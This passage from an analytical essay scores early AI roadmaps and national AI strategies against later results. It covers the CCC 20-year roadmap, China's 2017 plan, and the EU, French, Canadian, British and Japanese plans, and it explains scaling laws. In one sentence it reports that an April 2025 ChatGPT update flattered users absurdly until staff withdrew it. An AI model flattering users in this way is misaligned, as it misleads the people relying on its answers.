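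One of the roadmap's milestones for 2029 is voice interfaces that can recognise deaf speakers, strong accents and rare dialects. In November 2025 Meta released a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. In 78% of them, it got fewer than one character in ten wrong. For impaired speech, the University of Illinois has recorded hundreds of people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, motor neurone disease or the effects of a stroke. The winning system in a 2025 contest on these recordings got 8.1% of words wrong. That is accurate enough to be useful, but recognisers make far fewer errors with a clear speaker in a quiet room. The milestone gets 0.75 because deafness was not among the five conditions.

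The route mark for this ladder is 0.5. Gil and Selman asked for interchangeable modules, but companies instead trained single large networks on sound and pictures together. Gil and Selman also asked for shared recordings of people of different ages and abilities, and the Illinois project closely matches that request.

The first milestone in the ladder on **emotions** is for AI to reason about how its own actions affect people's feelings. GPT-4 could do this when asked. Half of the ten-year milestone is to read a short story and follow how the characters' feelings change. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence, most of which describe a short scene and ask what someone feels or what would help. The models averaged 81% and people 56%. Current models also follow whole stories well, which is harder than judging a scene.

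The other half of the milestone is to predict a person's emotions after watching them "at work, play, or during training, for as little as 30 seconds". Psychologists doubt that faces and movements reveal emotions so reliably. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The contributors treated this half as a purely technical goal, but it is unclear whether it is desirable. The milestone gets 0.5.

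The roadmap's sequence of goals for online discussion began with measuring its quality. In 2019 Google's Perspective tool could already score comments for incivility, and the roadmap's contributors wanted measures of other qualities, such as whether people gave evidence. Google added experimental scores for reasoning, curiosity and respect in spring 2024.

The roadmap said that within ten years AI should "reliably identify factual and fraudulent claims" in a transcript, using the web. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a checker that works the way the contributors described, splitting a text into single claims and searching for each one. It agreed with human checkers 72% of the time, and in a sample of disagreements it was right in 76% of cases. Reliability is the difficulty. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that 20% of the answers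 AI assistants gave about the news had major accuracy problems. The assistants they tested date from mid-2025, and a mark of 0.75 allows for progress since then.

### Textbooks before robots

One series of milestones in the chapter on self-aware learning was reached out of order. It concerned intermediate representations, the internal descriptions that a network forms between its input and its output. Gil and Selman wrote that robotics was "likely to be the first field" to find good representations. The five-year milestone was for robots to learn complex activities in simulation from demonstration and practice, starting with manipulation and assembly. The ten-year milestone was conversational agents with broad competence. The 15-year milestone was a system that could read a textbook, work the exercises and prepare new teaching materials for individual students.

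The conversational agents came first, in 2022 and 2023, and textbooks followed. By July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are much harder than textbook exercises. That September Google released Learn Your Way, which rewrites a textbook chapter to suit a student's level and interests and adds quizzes and audio lessons. In a trial with 60 teenagers, those who used it scored 11 percentage points higher on a later test than those who read the chapter in an ordinary digital reader.

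Robots came last, in November 2025, when the company Physical Intelligence described a robot that learned from demonstrations, corrections and its own practice. It made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Because these tasks were real, they were harder than the simulated ones the contributors had specified, but the results came 15 months after the deadline.

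Progress on a separate set of milestones, for **handling objects**, is still behind schedule. The five-year milestone was for robots to work reliably in cluttered scenes and learn from non-experts. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, but specialists had supplied nearly all its training. The ten-year milestone adds handling liquids and soft objects, and working safely around people, including old people who need care. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it did not know.

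Both ladders get a route mark of 0.75. The contributors correctly expected robots to learn their own representations from real and simulated experience, because people could not design them by hand. They didn't foresee that the best robot controllers would start from models trained on text and pictures from the web.

The milestones for **maintenance and extensions** have the most precise numbers and scored lowest. AI systems in 2019 needed hundreds or thousands of engineers to build and maintain them. Under the roadmap, users would carry out at least 20% of maintenance and extensions within five years, and at least 80% after ten, just by interacting with the system. After 15 years, nobody would need to make routine inspections.

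No company publishes such a percentage, and it isn't obvious what to count. Chat assistants passed 80% long ago if every preference that a user saves counts as an extension, but they are probably far below 20% if the measure is hours of skilled work. An incident in April 2025 supports the stricter measure. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users noticed within days that it flattered them absurdly. They could tell it to stop, but OpenAI's staff had to withdraw the update to fix the problem for everybody. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, which reduces the human labour in upkeep, but engineers direct that work, not ordinary users.

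The contributors expected systems to maintain themselves by keeping models of themselves and records of their performance. Instead, users adjust assistants with written instructions and stored notes, so the route mark is 0.25.

### The pattern in the marks

The five-year milestones did well, averaging 0.75 when they fell due, compared with 0.32 for DARPA's 1983 targets. Five of the nine were complete on time, and two more were completed within 15 months of the deadline. Seven of the nine count as correct under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, about twice the rate they found for technology forecasts of up to ten years.

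This comparison makes the 2019 roadmap look better than it should. DARPA specified speeds and vocabulary sizes, while many of the roadmap's five-year milestones require only that a system "reason about" something. Whoever judges the milestones must also choose, with hindsight, which system met each one, and with stricter choices, several would have been met after the deadline.

The order of the milestones was much less accurate. The 15-year and 20-year milestones average 0.64, the same as the ten-year ones, but they should score well below them if the contributors had judged difficulty correctly. The contributors expected a repository that checks its own facts five years before a system that can read a textbook and teach from it, but the repository proved harder to build.

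Most of the unfinished milestones require a system to act physically or to keep improving through use after its engineers have finished training it. A newly released language model can read a film script or a chemistry paper, but learning concepts one at a time, maintaining itself and keeping a growing store of facts accurate all require continued improvement. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme did not solve the problem of continued learning either.

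Route marks average 0.25 for the four ladders from the workshop on integrated intelligence, 0.5 for the three on interaction and 0.75 for the two on self-aware learning. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense. The workshop on self-aware learning was about machine learning, and its participants expected systems to learn their representations, while the one on integrated intelligence leaned towards explicit knowledge and architectures modelled on the human mind.

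Some ladders that the selection rule left out give a more mixed picture:

- **Weather.** One five-year milestone was to find fields where machine learning, helped by scientific knowledge, could clearly beat the best physical models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast did this for weather in November 2023, when it beat Europe's leading physical model on about 90% of 1,380 measures. It learned from 39 years of weather records that a physical model had helped to reconstruct. The capability mark is 1 and the timing ratio 0.86.
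- **Cognitive architectures.** These are programs designed to imitate the overall organisation of the mind. Researchers were supposed to map all of them onto one common model within five years. They have proposed such a model and tested parts of it, but it is a long way from covering the field. The mark is 0.25.
- **Privacy.** Systems that see and hear were supposed to preserve privacy by 2024. Some devices process speech and images locally, but many popular assistants send them to a company's computers. The mark is 0.5 at best.

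Douglas reports that Gil prepared another set of forecasts for a scientific meeting in February 2020. Gil predicted that AI would independently reproduce major findings from scientific articles by 2030, serve as a research assistant by 2035, and be a co-author by 2040, pursuing its own hypotheses and writing up the results.

These also came early and out of order. Deep research tools were doing an assistant's work by February 2025, for a ratio of 0.33. In March 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its software had produced the hypothesis, experiments and text of a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a major conference. The company withdrew the paper by prior agreement. One workshop paper is weak evidence, and leading journals do not accept AI as an author, but the abilities Gil described for 2040 existed in some form after five years. Reproducing results took longer.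 By late 2025 an AI agent could rerun almost all the analyses in a test set of published papers, though it had the original code.

Neither the CCC nor its partner society seems to have published its own scorecard for the roadmap. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap for laboratories that AI helps to run, assesses each of its predecessor's milestones after one year. It also adds trust and governance as main subjects, because the year's events had shown that the rest of the plan depended on them. If the CCC had done a similar review in 2023, it could have set earlier dates for the textbook milestones and later ones for the robot milestones.

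### What the government built

Besides research grants, Gil and Selman wanted a national infrastructure with national research centres, "mission-driven" laboratories, shared data and software, and long-running contests. Each centre would cost about $100 million a year for at least ten years. Each laboratory would work in a real setting, such as a hospital or school, and spend about $100 million a year on research for several decades. They compared the laboratories with SLAC, the particle physics laboratory at Stanford, which had a budget of over $430 million a year.

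The table marks how far the United States carried out the main proposals. As with the Action Plan, these marks measure execution.

| Proposal | Closest result | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| National research centres | National AI Research Institutes, at about $4 million a year each | 0.25 |
| Mission-driven laboratories | Some institutes study classrooms and care at home; a network of remotely programmable laboratories is planned | 0.25 |
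| Shared data, software and computing | National AI Research Resource, as a pilot | 0.5 |
| Open Knowledge Network | A $26.7 million prototype | 0.25 |
| Long-running community contests | Many contests, most of them run by companies, non-profits or single agencies | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.35** |

The roadmap's influence is clearest in the **institutes**. The National Science Foundation (NSF) called for proposals in late 2019, and Douglas notes that the call cited the roadmap. The first seven institutes opened in 2020, and there were 25 by 2023. Like the proposed centres, they bring several universities together around a theme. But a typical institute received $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year, which is about 4% of what the contributors wanted for a centre. The 25 institutes combined cost about as much per year as one centre would have. In July 2025 the NSF announced another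 $100 million for five institutes.

The government has not built an AI-ready hospital or school at close to the proposed scale. The contributors also suggested AI-ready science laboratories. The planned network of remotely programmable laboratories would fit that description if it opens.

Shared **computing** got furthest. Congress ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource, and in January 2023 the task force running it recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF began a pilot a year later with ten other agencies and 25 companies and non-profits, which donated much of the computing. The pilot has served more than 600 research teams. In 2025 the NSF offered up to $35 million for a permanent operations centre, a small fraction of what the task force had recommended. Five years after the roadmap, researchers were still working out what a national resource should contain.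 *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, cites both the roadmap and the task force's plan.

The Open Knowledge Network was meant to be a public version of the huge collections of facts that companies like Google use in search. In 2023 the NSF and five other agencies funded 18 projects to build a prototype. It is useful to the scientists and officials whose data it connects, but leading AI systems do not depend on it.

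### Abilities without the programme

Most of the abilities the roadmap expected by 2024 exist, as does about a third of the programme it proposed. Gil and Selman had written that neither universities nor companies could solve the next generation of AI problems on their own. They thought companies pursued practical, near-term results, while universities asked the fundamental questions. This forecast was wrong for reading, conversation and much of reasoning. Companies developed these abilities first, through research that would not have paid off in the near term. Two weeks before the roadmap came out, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, the same amount that one national centre would have cost over ten years.

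Universities had trained the companies' researchers, and the roadmap notes that speech recognition took four decades of mostly academic research. The contributors could therefore reply that industry was not alone. Like the early federal grants for neural networks, this history supports the case for the funding that came before 2019, but it doesn't show that the additional programme was necessary for the abilities that followed.

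The milestones that are still unmet offer a better defence of the programme. The web gave companies an enormous amount of text, but it has little data on unusual speech or on how a robot should help an old person out of a chair. The roadmap described such data as scarce, expensive and hard to share, and proposed test homes and hospitals to collect them. The Illinois speech project supports this argument. A university runs it, five large technology companies pay for it, and recognisers trained on its recordings make fewer mistakes. But it is only one example, and robot companies are now collecting their own data by paying people to guide machines through chores. If they produce a reliable household robot before anyone builds a public test home, the programme will have been unnecessary for household robots too.

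Nobody has tried the programme at the proposed scale, so we can't yet tell whether it would have brought forward the milestones for robots and care.

The programme was also meant to make AI research more open, which the capability marks don't measure. The 2019 roadmap criticised Google for never releasing the network behind its Go program for other researchers to study. Today's strongest models are closed in the same way. Some of the openness the roadmap wanted has come from elsewhere, especially from Chinese companies that let anyone download their models. In August 2025 the NSF and the chipmaker NVIDIA also committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. The roadmap had named the institute as a small-scale example of a national centre.

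The roadmap also proposed personal assistants that would stay with people for life and whose data would belong to the user, not a third party. ChatGPT can now remember years of conversations with a user, but OpenAI stores those memories on its computers.

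## National strategies from China, Europe and elsewhere

The 20-year roadmap had to ask the US government for money, whereas national strategies were written by governments that already had it. Most of these strategies consist of a budget, a list of industries to support, and the global position the country hopes to reach. They contain few forecasts of what AI would be able to do. China's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 is the easiest to assess because two of its three target dates have passed.

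### What China planned to achieve

The table gives the main targets from DigiChina's translation.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Standing in the world | Level with other advanced countries | Some technologies and applications lead the world | The world's main centre of AI innovation |
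| Research | "Important progress" | "Major breakthroughs" in basic theory | Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence |
| Law | First ethical norms and rules in some areas | First AI laws, and the ability to assess security | More complete laws and norms |

The targets for the core AI industry were less bold than they looked. Growing from 150 billion yuan to 400 billion in five years required growth of 22% a year, and reaching 1 trillion five years later required 20% a year. The targets for China's international standing were riskier because, as the State Council admitted in the same document, the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

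The industry ministry's three-year plan, which covered the first stage, contained firmer technical forecasts. The ministry expected that by 2020 Chinese speech recognition would average 96% accuracy across several settings and translation between Chinese and English would exceed 85%, but it did not specify a test for either. Three Chinese companies had already claimed 97% for speech in November 2016, a year before the ministry published its target, though mostly for clear dictation. In March 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its system matched human translators on Chinese news stories. Capability marks of 0.75 for speech and 1 for translation seem fair.

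### How large is the core AI industry?

By the official count, China's core AI industry reached three times its 2025 target. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) quotes the industry minister, Li Lecheng, who valued it at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. That also exceeds the 2030 target, so the timing ratio is at most 0.63.

The 1.2 trillion yuan figure is rough, however. Ten weeks earlier, a national conference on industry had put the total at over 1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). Both statements can be true, but the difference between the two figures is half the 2025 target. The State Council's plan did not define "core" or "related". CGTN's *Value of China's AI industry hit 1.2 tln yuan in 2025* (2026) describes the 1.2 trillion as "output value", which usually means total production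 before subtracting what companies buy from each other, so a chip can count once when its maker sells it and again as part of a server.

Local figures suggest that officials define the AI industry broadly. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan, or 46% of the national total, while Shanghai produces about 4% of China's economic output. The city has many AI companies, but its officials may also count more kinds of business as AI than the ministry does.

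The Chinese consultancy iResearch put the industry at about 270 billion yuan in 2024, far below the estimate of over 900 billion from a research institute under the ministry. If the industry then grew by 32% a year, as iResearch expected, it reached about 360 billion in 2025 and narrowly missed the target.

| Year | Target for core industry (billion yuan) | iResearch | Official and industry bodies |
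|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 | About 150 | About 300 |
| 2025 | 400 | About 360 (projected) | Over 1,200 |

The 2020 target therefore gets 1 on either count, and the 2025 target gets 1 on the official count and 0.75 on the narrower one. The 2020 target for related industries gets 0.5, because iResearch estimated their size at about 570 billion yuan, little more than half of what the State Council had aimed for. The 2025 target of 5 trillion is best left unmarked. Li reported that more than 30% of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, and the total depends on how much of their output statisticians attribute to it.

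### China's standing

In 2020 Chinese companies were among the best in the world at recognising faces and speech, but they were well behind in language models. No Chinese laboratory had a model comparable to GPT-3 until 2021. The target of matching the world's best therefore scores 0.75.

The 2025 target gets a 1, partly because "some technologies" is an easy condition to meet. Stanford University's AI Index compared the leading models using people's votes for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Chinese companies led in consumer drones and soon also in language models that anyone can download.

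China could still meet its 2030 target of becoming the "main centre" of innovation, though people would have to agree on what makes a country the main centre. The strongest public models in December 2026 are American, so the minimum timing ratio is 0.70.

The targets for law score 1 for both dates. China published ethical principles for AI in 2019 and had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI by August 2023.

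### Did the plan name the right technology?

The State Council listed eight areas of basic theory:

- big-data intelligence, meaning systems that turn data into knowledge and decisions
- "cross-media" computing, which combines text, images and sound
- hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines work as one system
- swarm intelligence, in which very many people and machines solve problems together over the internet
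- coordination and control of autonomous machines
- advanced machine learning
- brain-inspired computing
- quantum computing

The State Council also listed eight "key general technologies", including knowledge bases with billions of entries, virtual reality, unmanned vehicles and AI chips. Language processing was last on the list, and the State Council expected it to advance through grammar, symbols for concepts and "deep semantic analysis".

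In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on mathematics and programming tests. Its development showed what had made Chinese models competitive. DeepSeek trained a large language model, then improved its reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The company kept costs down by using only a small part of the network for each word. It also let anyone download the model, which helped R1 spread quickly.

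Most of these ingredients appear somewhere in the 2017 plan. The State Council asked for research on unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled examples, and for computing clusters that could support "large-scale training". It made open-source sharing one of its four basic principles. The translation also lists "deep intensive learning", which is almost certainly deep reinforcement learning. But the plan does not combine these ingredients, and its 16 headings cover so much of AI research that they would have been hard to leave out. Quantum and brain-inspired computing contributed little or nothing to the models of 2025. Cross-media computing was a better choice, since leading models now handle text, images and sound together. A route mark of 0.25 for language models seems about right.

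### The state and the companies

*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. According to DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), investors' diaries were already full of meetings with chatbot start-ups in the summer the government's plan came out.

In November 2017 China's science ministry assigned national AI tasks to four companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. It did not ask any of them to build a general language model. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its research and had bought about 10,000 advanced American chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022.

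There is some evidence for the state's role too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city government set up in 2018, trained some of China's first very large language models. Its researchers included founders of Zhipu and Moonshot, two leading AI companies. Chinese universities also supplied researchers. A 2025 study by the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. The plan had called for AI degrees, but the first 35 universities got permission to offer them only in 2019. Their first students graduated in 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded, so older investment in Chinese universities probably mattered more.

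The government also promoted computing centres. According to China Daily (2026), China's computing capacity for AI reached 1,590 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), and Chinese companies released several AI chips that year. But China remained weak in high-end chips, a problem the State Council had admitted in 2017. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to chips, not money.

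Nobody can know what China would have done without the plan, but the state probably deserves most credit where it was a major customer, as with cameras and city management, and companies deserve most of the credit for language models. This division partly follows the plan itself, which listed "market-dominant" among its principles and let companies choose the technical route.

### The European Union: a target met and a gap doubled

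The EU's Coordinated Plan of December 2018 aimed to make Europe the world's leading region for advanced, ethical and secure AI. It contained 60 measures, 43 for the European Commission and 17 for member states. Its main numerical targets were €20 billion in total public and private investment over 2018–2020, and then €20 billion a year for a decade.

The European Court of Auditors (2024), in *EU-ambitie op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie*, found that investment had passed the first target. But the gap between American and European investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. The Commission had no documented analysis to justify the €20 billion target, had not specified how to measure it, and left it unchanged when it revised the plan in 2021. European countries already published more peer-reviewed AI papers than anyone else, so a shortage of research was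 not the obvious problem. But Europe and Central Asia filed only 4% of the world's AI patents in 2021.

The auditors also compared the plan with the three American ones. The US plans set out detailed research priorities, while the European plan asked for more research without choosing topics. Its only performance targets were for investment. An assessor therefore has almost nothing by which to judge the European plan's foresight, and can only check whether the Commission and member states did what they promised.

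The Commission had pledged €1.5 billion of its own research money for 2018–2020 and spent nearly all of it. It then fell €600 million short of the €2 billion planned for 2021 and 2022 because the EU's new research programme started late (Science|Business, *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*, 2024). The EU plan also encouraged all 28 member states to publish national strategies by June 2019. Ten met the deadline, including five that had published before the plan existed. Four countries still had no strategy in mid-2023.

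Governments accepted much of this criticism. Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI* quotes a document in which member states wrote that the 2018 investment targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark".

A later EU law set a target for 75% of firms to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. The European Court of Auditors describes the target as covering AI alone, which would make it much harder to reach. The share of firms using AI was 8% in 2021 and about 20% in 2025, so it would have to rise by 11 percentage points a year to reach 75%.

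### France

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's strategy in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. The government planned to spend about €1.5 billion by 2022. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the national audit court (Cour des comptes) put the amount committed at just under €1.3 billion, though officials had great difficulty reconstructing the accounts.

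Spending priorities changed greatly within the total. Research received €588 million, a third more than planned. Support for businesses fell from €390 million to €114 million, and none of the €128 million for university teaching outside doctorates was spent. By 2025, about a third of Villani's recommendations remained largely undone.

The French government announced a second phase in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, to spread AI through the economy. The auditors found that it had not anticipated generative AI. When generative AI became urgent, France appeared almost completely dependent on foreign technology, and officials moved money from other programmes. They eventually set aside €136 million for generative AI, out of a budget that had shrunk by a third to just under €1.1 billion. Helping companies adopt AI, the phase's intended purpose, got €10 million.

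The change of course seems to have helped. France had one company building generative models at the start of 2023 and about ten soon afterwards. The best known, Mistral, was started by former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, so it is again hard to say how much credit the strategy deserves. Some parts of the strategy made little progress. The government announced its largest research scheme in 2021 but committed no money to it until the end of 2024.

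### Canada, Britain and Japan

Canada's 2017 strategy was a C$125 million programme to attract researchers and train students, mostly through institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Several pioneers of neural networks and reinforcement learning worked in these cities, so Canada was funding the right people before most governments had noticed them, and it did not need to predict which technique would succeed.

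Canada struggled to keep its high international standing in AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) cites an estimate that Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when Canada ranked sixth. The second phase of the strategy easily beat its targets for activity, such as research partnerships and graduates, but it met one target for Canada's international ranking and missed another. In 2024, fewer than 5% of Canadian firms used AI.

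The clearest error of foresight in Canada's strategy was underestimating the demand for computing power. The second phase, launched in 2021, included C$40 million for computing, and most of that work ran one to two years late. Demand then grew so fast, especially from language models, that the 2024 budget included C$2 billion for computing, 50 times as much.

**Britain** published a ten-year strategy in September 2021 to become a "global AI superpower". Unusually, the government listed its assumptions. It expected that progress would depend on people, data, computing power and finance, that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy, and that regulation would have to keep pace. All three deserve a 1, though they were fairly safe predictions by 2021. The government's execution of the strategy was more uneven. It had wanted the public sector to set an example, but the National Audit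 Office reported in March 2024 that 37% of the government bodies it surveyed were using AI. A large public AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025.

**Japan** adopted an AI strategy and an "industrialization roadmap" in March 2017. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Japan AI Strategy* lists the strategy's main areas as productivity, health, mobility and information security. The government expected use of AI and data to grow first within separate industries, then among the public, and finally across connected industries. The first stage was almost certain to happen, and the later ones are too vague to assess. In a new strategy in 2019, Japan's Cabinet Office gave more attention to an ageing, shrinking population and decaying infrastructure, and cautioned that AI alone could not solve these problems. Its *AI Strategy 2022* added plans for resilience in response to the pandemic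 and the danger of earthquakes.

The next table marks how far governments carried out the pledges and targets that have clear results.

| Strategy | Pledge or target | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | €20 billion of investment in 2018–2020 | Exceeded | 1 |
| EU, 2018 | €2 billion of Commission money in 2021–2022 | €1.4 billion | 0.75 |
| EU, 2018 | National strategies from all 28 members by June 2019 | Ten | 0.25 |
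| France, 2018 | €1.5 billion by 2022 | Just under €1.3 billion | 0.75 |
| Canada, second phase | At least fourth in the G7 on one AI index | Third | 1 |
| Canada, second phase | Second on another AI index | Third | 0.5 |

### What the strategies shared

Governments had great confidence in data from particular industries and public services. China's State Council listed "massive data resources" and huge demand for applications among the country's unique advantages. France built a platform for health data, the EU planned shared "data spaces" for whole industries, and Japan's roadmap depended on connecting data across fields. Such data are useful for medical software or factory inspection, but the models that changed AI after 2020 learned mostly from public text, and each could work in many industries.

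China and Japan also expected a great deal from robots. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, which supports the State Council's confidence in the market. But most industrial robots still repeat movements that engineers have programmed, so the installations are weak evidence that the "smart" robots in its plan have arrived.

The American plans differed from those of other countries mainly in their purpose. Federal officials described research problems that companies might neglect, and set no target for the size of the AI industry or the country's global rank. Other governments treated commercial use as a central aim and tried to create or attract the kind of companies that America already had. China's State Council combined an industrial policy with a list of research topics as broad as the American one.

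## Whether the roadmaps foresaw scaling, and what else they misweighted

The federal and Chinese plans listed so many research topics that almost every important development since then appears somewhere in them, but a list that broad can still be wrong about which topics matter most. The most important case is scaling, which means improving AI systems mainly by training larger models on more data with more computing power.

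### Counting headings and pages

Someone grading a roadmap can measure its emphasis by counting funding, milestones, pages or headings. Funding is the best measure where figures exist, because agencies usually fund what they think is important. But the 2016 federal plan has no budgets for individual topics, and the CCC's 20-year roadmap includes none for most of its research topics. Page and heading counts are cruder, because some subjects take longer to explain and a heading counts the same whether two paragraphs or two pages follow it.

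The National Science and Technology Council divided the first six strategies of the 2016 plan into 28 topics, each with its own heading. The table groups these topics by subject.

| Subject | Headings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, ethics, trust and security | 8 | 29% |
| Standards and testing | 4 | 14% |
| Data | 3 | 11% |
| Working with people | 3 | 11% |
| Theory, general AI and human-like AI | 3 | 11% |
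| Robots and perception | 2 | 7% |
| Computing hardware for AI | 1 | 4% |
| Language | 1 | 4% |
| Teams of AI systems | 1 | 4% |
| AI for designing and running hardware; open-source software | 2 | 7% |

The one topic on hardware for AI got two paragraphs, and the second is mostly about handling streams of data. The three data headings are about cleaning, curating and sharing datasets, not about gathering as much text as possible. Counting them as part of scaling, along with the hardware topic, would give four out of 28, or 14%.

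According to its contents list, Gil and Selman's CCC roadmap has about 41 pages on technical challenges: 15 on interaction with people, 15 on machine learning and robots, five on knowledge repositories, three on combining different abilities, two on human intelligence and one on adapting to context. No heading in the list mentions computing power. Of the 26 milestone ladders from the first two workshops, four are about knowledge repositories and none is about larger models, more computing power or learning from unlabelled text.

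In 2024 Anson Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and colleagues estimated that extra computing power accounted for 60 to 95% of the recent improvement in how well language models predict text, and better methods for the rest. A topic's share of the headings needn't match its share of progress, since a recommendation to buy more chips takes only a sentence. Still, a reader of either document would not have guessed that computing power would soon matter more than anything else on the list.

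### What a scaling law says

A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts: the lower the probability it gave to the words that actually followed, the higher the loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates the loss to the resources used in training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives one in this form:

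*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the computing power used for training, and engineers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from small training runs. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next word.

Suppose, using made-up values to keep the arithmetic simple, that *a* is 2, *c* is 1 and *b* is −0.097, so 10ᵇ is about 0.8. Each tenfold increase in computing power then removes about a fifth of the removable loss.

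| Computing power (smallest run = 1) | Removable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.82 |

An engineer who had done only the first three runs could predict the losses for the other two. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. At the same ratio, the next two falls should be about 0.26 and 0.20, giving losses of 2.02 and 1.82. In this example, halving the removable loss takes about 1,300 times as much computing power.

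OpenAI made this kind of prediction for GPT-4. Its engineers fitted the formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after the main training run started, they very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), general performance improves smoothly with the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of training, but specific behaviours may be unpredictable. Forecasters can therefore predict the loss without knowing what a model will be able to do. Someone who knew the scaling law in 2019 could have forecast much better language models, but not when one would draft a legal argument.

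Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first well-known scaling law for language models in January 2020. They found an exponent of about −0.05 for computing power, so a tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held as computing power grew more than a millionfold. Some of their advice was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Their model beat one four times its size, trained with about the same computing power, because it had learned from more than four times as much text.

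### What the planners could have read

Nobody had published a scaling law for language models when the first federal plan came out in October 2016, but the task force had cited a paper that contained something similar for speech. *Deep Speech 2*, which researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published in December 2015, reported that a network's errors fell by about 40% each time its training data grew tenfold, over a range from 120 to 12,000 hours of speech. The task force cited the paper as evidence that AI had overtaken people at speech recognition, and did not mention the relationship between data and errors.

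Two years later, another Baidu team looked for the same pattern in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that errors followed a power law in all four. No theory explained how steep the curves were, but the paper still concluded that its results "underscore the importance of continued computational scaling".

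*AI and Compute*, an analysis OpenAI published in May 2018, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable connections, trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, and the larger ones did better on a range of tasks they had not been trained for.

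A month later, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computing power had been the most effective "by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if computing power will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available.

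Planners had reasonable grounds to doubt scaling. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week that the successful image-recognition networks depended on a structure people had designed, and that chips were no longer improving as fast as before. GPT-2 was also unimpressive at many tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, the model's summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

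| Document | Evidence public by then |
|---|---|
| Federal plan, October 2016 | *Deep Speech 2* |
| Chinese plan, July 2017 | The same |
| AI Next, September 2018 | Also Hestness and colleagues; *AI and Compute* |
| Federal update, June 2019 | Also GPT-2; Sutton |
| CCC roadmap, August 2019 | The same |
| Federal update, May 2023 | Also Kaplan and colleagues; GPT-3; Hoffmann and colleagues; GPT-4 |

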